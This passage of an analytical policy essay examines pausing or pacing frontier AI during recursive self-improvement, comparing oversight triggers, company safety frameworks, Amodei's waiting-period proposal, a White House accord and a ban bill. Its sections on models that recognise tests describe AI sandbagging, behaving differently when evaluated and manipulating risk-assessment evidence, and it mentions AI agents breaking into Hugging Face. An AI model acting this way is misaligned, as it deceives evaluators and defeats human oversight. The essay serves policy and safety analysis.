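- Some campaigners may turn to violence, and polarised politics may make careful rules impossible.
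- AI companies may unite to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.

Another five concern pauses that come at the wrong time or have gaps:

- A pause that comes too early may seem pointless, so people refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Bad rules may produce paperwork that takes effort away from real safety work.
- Development may move underground or to less careful companies and countries.
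- An exemption for national security may shift work to the military, with less public scrutiny and a greater risk of a coup.
- Parties to an international agreement may cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

The remaining five can happen even if the pause holds:

- A recession may make people more pessimistic and more willing to fight over resources.
- People stay exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might reduce.
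- The system that enforces the pause may become a tool of political control.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- A temporary pause may become permanent, and people would then never get the benefits of superintelligence.

One commenter replied that many of these are failures to pause properly, not reasons against pausing. For example, a pause that also covered research on chips and algorithms would leave no store of unused improvements. That is true, but a government has to choose among pauses it can enforce, and stopping all such research is much harder than stopping a few large training runs. The commenter also thought that a pause in 2023 might have been too early but that one in 2026 probably would not be.

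Support for a pause may run out if it starts too early, so a government has some reason to save its effort for the transition. Several of the other harms of a pause depend more on its length and enforcement than on its timing. A six-month pause gives secret projects less time to catch up than a ten-year one, and people are more likely to believe it will end. Bostrom also worries that whenever the end date arrives, those in charge may prefer one more delay. If they do, a short pause could become the permanent ban it was meant to avoid.

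He therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra safety work. This needs no new enforcement system, and it ends when a rival catches up. But Bostrom notes that whoever leads is only a few months ahead. That might cover the first 3.6 months of his schedule but probably not the following year, and an intelligence explosion could shorten the usable time further. A longer pause would need government action or an agreement between rivals. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were level, they could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

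### Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster progress in technology as a whole can raise the risk in each period yet lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. One reason is that societies spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. Another is that they get richer sooner and so, as in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, give up more consumption for safety.

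Waiting adds to the total risk when the danger is state risk, which builds up with each year spent at a given level of technology. Suppose the world has to pass through five levels, each with a hazard of 1% a year. If each level lasts ten years, the total risk is about 39%. If each lasts five years, it is about 22%. But if the danger comes from the four steps between levels, moving twice as fast doesn't reduce the risk, and it increases the risk if each step gets less safety work.

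In their 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that stopping is safe only if no dangerous technology exists yet. If one already exists, new technology may provide the remedy. They find that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

This is a strong argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one against pausing AI at the transition. The 2024 result concerns an acceleration that speeds up all sectors equally, whereas an intelligence explosion would speed up AI far more than vaccines, laws or the training of inspectors. A pause on the most capable AI systems could also leave the rest of the economy growing, so defences against other dangers could keep improving.

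The second reason depends on rich societies spending their wealth on safety. A reply in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however much they consume. Two rich countries racing to superintelligence could each want more safety and still refuse to slow down. Growth would then give them more money for safety research, but not the time to use the results. An agreement to slow down together could reduce the risk more than further growth would.

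## What should bring special oversight into force

Oversight that applies only during the transition, such as a pause or a team of inspectors, needs a measurable condition to trigger it. A start date would be hard to set in law because forecasts of the transition differ by decades. People have to be able to check the condition while there is still time to act, and it should be hard for companies to avoid. The table compares five possible triggers.

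| Trigger | What it measures | Who can measure it | When it fires | How companies could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations used to train a model | The company; outsiders can estimate it from chips and electricity | Before training ends | Train more efficiently, or spend the computing on running the model |
| Tested capabilities | Performance on dangerous tasks | Anyone with full access to the model | After training, ideally before use | Test weakly |
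| AI's share of AI research | Work that AI does with little supervision | Company staff | As recursive self-improvement gets going | Have people approve work they haven't read |
| Speed of progress | Gains between successive models | Company staff, since the newest models are secret | Months after the pace changes | Choose a favourable baseline |
| Listed traits | Whether a system can do certain things, such as hack computers | Regulators and courts | Possibly years before the transition | Dispute the wording |

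### Training compute

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. State officials must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

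Amodei's June 2026 proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

Compute has three advantages as a trigger. Developers know roughly how much they will use before the model exists, and a model can't change the figure by behaving well. Large training runs are also hard to hide, because a run of 10^26 operations occupies 30,000 chips for about three months if each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

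But neither threshold marks the transition. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so leading developers had passed the EU's threshold before the act became law. Raising the threshold would help only briefly, because training keeps getting more efficient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses an example in which developers triple both their compute and their training efficiency each year. At that rate of efficiency gain, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years.

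A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated faster when AI is speeding up AI research. In Anthropic's example, gains in compute and efficiency multiply to ninefold growth a year, and doubling the pace means 81-fold growth. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, and the compute needed for a given capability then falls tenfold in about eight months.

The other weakness is that neither law counts the computing used to run a finished model, though both count later rounds of training, such as reinforcement learning. A developer can get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies that check each other's work. If a model uses 2 × 10^11 operations per token (an invented but realistic figure), running it at the 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI's chips can generate would use 10^26 operations in 50 days. That equals California's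 threshold for training, but none of it would count. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times more computing than the public does.

Lawmakers could set a threshold for all the computing a company uses for AI research. Amodei's spending test partly captures this total, since research spending includes both training and running models, but a company would still be exempt if each of its models stayed below 10^25 operations. Compute is more useful for identifying which few companies to watch than for determining when the transition has begun.

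### The companies' thresholds for AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary safety framework with thresholds for AI that does AI research. These thresholds come closer to what matters about the transition.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets a threshold that can be met in either of two ways. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the fastest rate the company has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation, rather than hiring or extra chips, must plausibly be a substantial cause of this acceleration, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

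Some of this wording favours early action, because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, and automation only has to be a plausible cause. But Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions are met.

Small changes in wording can move the trigger by months. According to a change log from Anthropic (2026), readers could have taken an earlier version of its threshold to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, which takes a much larger rise in productivity. Research staff polled in March had reported a median fourfold gain in output, so the company would have had good reason to declare the threshold crossed that spring if it had meant productivity. In August it was still denying that the threshold, as clarified, had been crossed.

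The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model rates "High" if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps every one of them as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. Evidence of this could be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or several months in which each generation of models takes a fifth of the time to develop that it took in 2024. These definitions may have changed since then. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

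The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

OpenAI has declared that it has crossed its lower threshold. In its November system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and the related GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic has said only that it may soon meet its threshold. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below both levels in its November 2025 report on the model.

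Declaring that a model has reached a risk threshold does not necessarily stop its release. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added stronger safeguards and released it that month.

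Companies also change their rules as their models approach the thresholds. OpenAI began rewriting its rules when Astra was close to the Critical threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic's old policy required it to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. The company replaced this requirement with more flexible responses, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors raced ahead. That reasoning is understandable for a single company, and it is a good reason to have someone else set the trigger.

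### Measuring the loop directly

The share of AI research that AI does is close to the definition of the transition, but the figure depends on how it is measured. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. In August, AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. The share of code would have passed a threshold of 50%, but the share of work done with only high-level supervision would not have. The second measure is better, though a company could keep its figure low by requiring employees to approve each step, whether or not they understood it.

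A trigger could also fire too late if it is set at the full automation of AI research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on risks from automated research and found that the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

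Basing the trigger on the speed of progress avoids arguments about who did the work, but only people with access to unreleased models can measure that speed well. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. As new models arrived, the estimated acceleration at Anthropic went from at least 1.5 times in one system card to about 1.7 in another and 1.9 in METR's assessment. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A model that already gets nearly every question right can't show much improvement, so the measured pace could slow even as progress speeds up.

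METR's assessment is the closest thing so far to an official measurement, and it depended on Anthropic's goodwill. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its findings had no legal effect, and an inspector whose findings could trigger expensive legal duties would face much more resistance.

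Even with good access, measurement may not show whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's 95% interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes Anthropic's threshold of 2. With evidence this uncertain, the burden of proof matters more than whether the legal threshold is 1.8 or 2.2. Special oversight would start at once if the company had to prove that the pace hadn't doubled, but not if a regulator had to prove that it had.

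Anthropic has already had trouble judging whether a model had crossed an older threshold for automated research. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This commitment provides some of the threshold's benefit without requiring anyone to agree on exactly when a model crosses it.

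### A ban that may already cover today's AI

A law can also list what a system must not be able to do. A bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 takes this approach. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

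This is far broader than Bostrom's definition, which requires AI to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. It is even broader than AGI, since a system can match people in a broad range of tasks without matching them in the full range.

Whether present systems qualify depends on which humans they are compared with and how many tasks count as a broad range. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Present systems also at least match an average adult at translation, programming and legal drafting, so a prosecutor could fairly call the range broad.

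On its ordinary meaning, the definition probably covers the strongest systems of 2026. A defence lawyer could argue that "human cognitive performance" means expert performance, and that models still do badly at some expert work. In Anthropic's tests, for example, they rarely improved on a researcher's decision when it was already good. But the definition doesn't mention experts or require success at every task.

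The phrase about easy modification widens the ban further. A company can't escape it by adding a filter that could be removed the next day. The ban could also cover a weaker model that anyone can download, if a few days of extra training would bring that model up to the level in the definition.

The bill also defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. Del Schlangen argues in Reason that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that the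 leading companies have now. People could debate whether METR's doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill puts no such qualifier on "automate".

The best argument for a wide definition is that AI improves unevenly. Under Bostrom's definition, a company could keep building a system without special oversight until its last weak skill caught up, and by then the system might be beyond anyone's control. A wide definition applies earlier, when people can still inspect the system and remove its dangerous abilities. The first trait on the list also describes roughly where the transition begins, so it is a sensible trigger for special oversight.

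The sponsors may also want the ban to cover today's systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack by existing OpenAI agents in his announcement. Someone who thinks those agents are already too dangerous will not mind that the definition includes them.

That defence is a better argument for a wide inspection trigger than for a wide criminal ban. The bill includes prison sentences, which Schlangen notes would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. Engineers need to know in advance which systems could send them to prison, and wording about a broad range of tasks doesn't make that clear. The wording also fits the bill's stated aim poorly. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes that aim as preventing "machines humans cannot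 control", but a machine can match people at many tasks and still be easy to control.

An earlier Senate bill shows how lawmakers could narrow the definition. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. The second condition resembles the 2026 wording, but the other two concern independence and control. The 2025 bill would use its definition mainly to decide what a government testing programme should assess, where a mistake would do much less harm than in a criminal trial.

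The test of whether AI could disempower humanity addresses the danger most directly. But nobody can safely run it, and the answer depends partly on how much access the system has and how well people defend themselves. An expert inspector could use the test to guide their judgement, but it would work poorly as a measurement.

### Systems that outsiders haven't seen

Oversight that begins only when a model is released could miss the model's most dangerous use, since a company can have the model help build its successor for months before release. Anthropic's policy says that in the near term, sabotage by misaligned AI is most likely to be a concern inside AI companies, where models could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe.

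The public already learns of threshold crossings after a long delay. On 5 November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models, as they stood sixteen weeks earlier on 15 July, might have passed the early-warning threshold. At twice the old pace, those sixteen weeks contained as much progress as about thirty-two weeks would have before.

California's SB 53 provides some oversight of AI models used inside the companies that develop them. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The EU's AI Act is built around models that companies place on the market, and its recitals leave unclear how fully it covers a model that a company uses only for its own research. Some disclosure is voluntary. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment.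 But developers normally publish a system card when they release the model, after the internal use it describes has begun.

To catch internal use, a trigger would have to apply when a company first lets a model work on its own code and training runs. The company can easily date that moment, but outsiders would need access to its logs, or employees willing to report it, to verify the date.

### Models that recognise tests

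Another weakness of capability tests is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't guarantee it will keep meeting its standard for preventing sabotage, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

A model might suspect that a task is a test and still do exactly what it would have done otherwise. If it suspected a test just as often during real work, its suspicion wouldn't help it tell the two apart.

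The danger is a model that suspects it is being tested much more often during evaluations than during real work. For example, a model might suspect a test in 95% of evaluations but only 10% of real tasks, and break rules only when it suspects nothing, in 5% of those cases. It would then break rules in 0.25% of evaluations and 4.5% of real tasks, a rate eighteen times as high.

That example concerns behaviour, whereas most triggers depend on ability. To stay below a capability threshold it would otherwise cross, a model would have to hide what it can do, which evaluators call sandbagging. Developers can partly guard against this by training the model on the tested task and checking whether its score rises sharply. They can also look at what the model achieves in ordinary work. A company would notice if its models were speeding up research, even if their test scores were low.

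More realistic tests would also help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool. A test built from real work should be harder for a model to recognise, although a capable model might still detect small differences from actual use.

Anthropic's policy anticipates that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, assessors will have to consider that AI may have manipulated the evidence. Such manipulation would undermine capability tests, measures of AI's share of the work, and estimates of progress. It would affect counts of chips and electricity least, so compute remains a useful check on other evidence even though it cannot show when the transition occurs.

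### Starting too early or too late

Special oversight that starts too early costs money, delays useful products and occupies inspectors with systems that don't need them. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead. If every new model triggers oversight, companies and officials may also learn to treat it as a formality. When oversight starts too late, a flawed model may already have helped build its successors, and investigators may have to rely on evidence that AI produced.

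A simple rule can weigh these costs. Let P be the probability that the transition has begun, c the cost of a month of unnecessary oversight, and d the harm from a month in which oversight was needed but missing. Waiting one more month saves c with probability 1 − P and costs d with probability P. It is therefore time to start once P × d is greater than (1 − P) × c, which is the same as

P > c/(c + d).

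If a month without needed oversight does 19 times as much harm as a month of unnecessary oversight, governments should bring special oversight into force when the probability that it is needed reaches 5%. If the harms are equal, governments should wait until that probability reaches 50%.

METR's numbers can illustrate the rule if we use a doubled pace of progress as a proxy for the start of the transition. If we treat METR's interval as a probability distribution around 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that Anthropic's pace has at least doubled. It would then be worth starting oversight unless the burden of a month of oversight exceeded two thirds of the harm it was meant to prevent. The 40% is on the high side, because the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and because a company can double its pace before AI can do most of the research itself. Even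 at 10%, the rule supports any measure whose burden is less than a ninth of the harm.

The rule also implies that different measures should have different triggers. Keeping logs and admitting inspectors impose little burden, so they should start while the transition is still unlikely to have begun. Halting training imposes a heavy burden, so it needs much stronger evidence. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding versions of the safeguards.

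Governments could use computing and research spending to decide which companies have to admit inspectors. From inside those companies, inspectors could track how much of the research AI does and how fast it is progressing, including on models that nobody plans to release. Their findings would provide the evidence for any more burdensome measure. If a company withheld information the inspectors needed, the law could treat that as grounds for moving to the next stage of oversight, which would remove much of the benefit of secrecy.

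## What has been proposed for the transition

OpenAI called for special oversight of superintelligence in May 2023. Three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The authority would cover projects above some level of capability or computing power. It could inspect them, demand audits, test them against safety standards and restrict how companies deployed the resulting systems. Weaker models would need no licence or audit.

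The three also suggested that leading developers could agree on a maximum yearly growth rate for frontier capability. This was an early version of pacing, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. They didn't specify a rate or a penalty for exceeding it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little. He wrote that the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing down after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet,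 a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

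### Amodei's outline for a law

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November. Amodei wrote that companies had to slow down "at this most treacherous stretch of the journey", so he does think the danger is unusually high during this period. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants Congress to pass a law with five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*:

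- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test and audit the models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.
- The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

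The first and fourth parts would cover internal use of models, unlike rules that take effect only when a model is released. The evaluators would provide much of the verification. Amodei compares them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic has already let in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

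Under one proposal, the government could block commercial releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, following a defined administrative process. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which would need new legal powers, decide when a pause is warranted. A company that obeyed all the rules could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness, and states could pass stricter rules in most areas. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with the points on liability and state rules, although he thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate" overall.

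How often the government used its power would depend on the definition of unacceptable risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that in October Politico obtained a confidential draft of a proposal by Anthropic. Under the proposal, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53 uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk. These thresholds are far below an existential catastrophe, and a model might well cross them before the transition begins. A rule based on them would therefore be closer to ordinary safety regulation than to special oversight of the transition.

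According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has also proposed a framework that would make a strengthened Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. The institute argues that the framework presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations, and that some steps depend on others OpenAI left unstated. The same criticism seems to apply to Amodei's outline. Officials can't decide whether safety has kept up with capability until they can measure both, and they can't enforce a waiting period until someone inside the company can see which model is doing what.

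### Limiting chips or judging safety

A government could pace development by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or by blocking each new model until its developer had good enough safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, according to Johnson, because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A company that solved its safety problems could proceed, whereas a limit on computing power would hold back careful and careless companies equally.

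In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers limits on chips over blocking models. Blocking requires someone to judge how safe a model is, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested decisions. He would still give the government the power to block models, since the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

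A limit on research chips is easier to check and would become more effective as AI took over research. If people do the research, halving the chips reduces the number of experiments but not the number of researchers. If AI does nearly all of it, the researchers run on those chips too, so halving the chips halves both and, in the simple model used earlier, halves the speed of research. The limit would restrict safety research along with dangerous research unless inspectors checked what the chips were being used for.

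### Fourteen days or ninety

The waiting period is the part of Amodei's outline aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement. A model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. AI companies have for years used models for unremarkable tasks such as speeding up calculations on their chips and writing code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should let it. The waiting period is his attempt to draw a line between these two kinds of activity.

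Anthropic has set itself a shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, but it can still use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Parekh notes that Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

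Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait per generation of Claude so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. If all progress halts during each wait, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks six generations may be far too many, which would make the gain smaller. Under the same assumptions, the waits Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540 days.

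Progress would continue during the waits, however, because the company could keep using its older models. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets the company back only w × (1 − 1/s) days. The third column of this table uses an invented s of 1.5. The last column gives Lifland's median projections for how much such waits would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, if companies kept to them throughout.

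| Wait per generation | Six generations, if progress halts | Six generations, if older models keep working | Lifland's projected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days | about 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days | 3.5 months or more |
| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days | up to 5 months |

The third column is close to Lifland's figures partly by luck, since his model doesn't assume six generations and has very wide uncertainty. But both calculations suggest that the real delay is about a third of the simple total. Lifland expects the longer waits to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the shorter one by two weeks. He also generously assumes that the 60 to 90 days would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

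In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On Lifland's projections, the waits Amodei proposes would add less than six months, so the rest of even a one-year delay would have to come from blocking models or from some other limit.

The average delay understates the effect of the waits, though, because they would slow a fast loop much more than a slow one. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait makes it 8% longer. If AI has cut a generation to 30 days, the same wait makes it 47% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it four times as long. However quickly companies learned to train models, one model could help build the next at most four times a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 times a year with a 14-day wait. The waits would therefore slow development most during a runaway intelligence explosion, when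 slowing down would be most valuable.

A company could weaken the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" better than the last. Developers already update models between major releases, so they might do this without meaning to cheat. The law could prevent this by requiring each version to be compared with the last one that completed a full wait. Ten successive 5% improvements would then count as a 63% gain, and the company would have to start a waiting period well before the tenth.

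The value of a wait also depends on how people use it. In 14 days a company could run automated tests, look for signs that an earlier model had tampered with the training, and let safety researchers try the new model. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60. Longer waits would also let a company fix what the evaluators found and test the model again. Even the longest wait is a little shorter than the first burst of safety research that Bostrom assumes in his case for a late pause.

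Amodei points to a bigger sacrifice, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment, and will delay it further if progress is unsatisfactory. In Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is this small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run can start later with better methods.

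The Straits Times reports that the delay also helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. At the end of November, more than 100 technical staff, including some of the most senior people who had worked on capabilities, were moving to safety and security work.

Häggström criticizes Anthropic on moral grounds for wanting a 60 to 90-day wait but refusing to adopt one until its competitors must do the same. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. That principle is hard to dispute if Anthropic's model would be the one that caused the catastrophe. But if OpenAI were only a month behind and equally likely to cause it, a 90-day wait by Anthropic alone would delay the danger by at most a month. That would be a reason for Anthropic not to wait 90 days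 alone, but it wouldn't show that 14 days is the right length, because a month's delay would still be worthwhile.

### The employees' letter and the White House accord

Pressure to slow down also came from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The employees asked for the means of slowing down but did not say when governments should use them, and the letter sets no limits that a company could violate.

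That request was modest, which may explain why so many employees could sign the letter. Institute for Progress researchers Fist and Khan, with colleagues, assessed the letter's claims in the think tank paper *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They report that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but they found some parts of the case less clear. They recommend measures that they think would give governments little reason for regret, whether or not governments later choose to slow AI down.

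The *AI 2040* plan from the AI Futures Project puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks starting with domestic regulation might be good. A country that has already learned to inspect its own companies could offer tested methods in a treaty.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control. The first monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and is meant to stop models from hacking systems by accident. The second is an internal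 team that checks that these controls work, and the third is an independent outside auditor that checks them again. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board that oversees everyone involved and makes sure they fix any problems.

Amodei sees the accord as support for steps like his embedded evaluators. The accord's outside auditor is the closest match to them, but nothing in its four layers limits how fast a company can progress or makes it wait before using a new model. Jensen Huang signed the accord for Nvidia after disagreeing with Amodei's September call to slow down, which suggests that he saw the accord and the call as very different commitments.

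The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under the accord. Despite its name, the accord applies to frontier models in general, whether or not the transition has begun, so it isn't special oversight in the sense used here.

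### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further than any of these. It would permanently ban superintelligence, under a definition so broad that it may cover today's strongest systems. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was operating and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one to the public, Roll Call reports.

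The department would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of scientific and technical advisers. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, it would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities. It would also supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown or launching unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Anyone who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

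The pause would end when the department had finished its preparations, regardless of what researchers had learned about safety by then. If Congress funded the department quickly, development could resume before anyone knew how to control the next generation of models. A president who opposed the department could leave it unstaffed to prolong the pause, or rush out weak rules to end it. A condition based on evidence about the models would fit the purpose better, though officials would then face the same contested judgements that worry Lifland.

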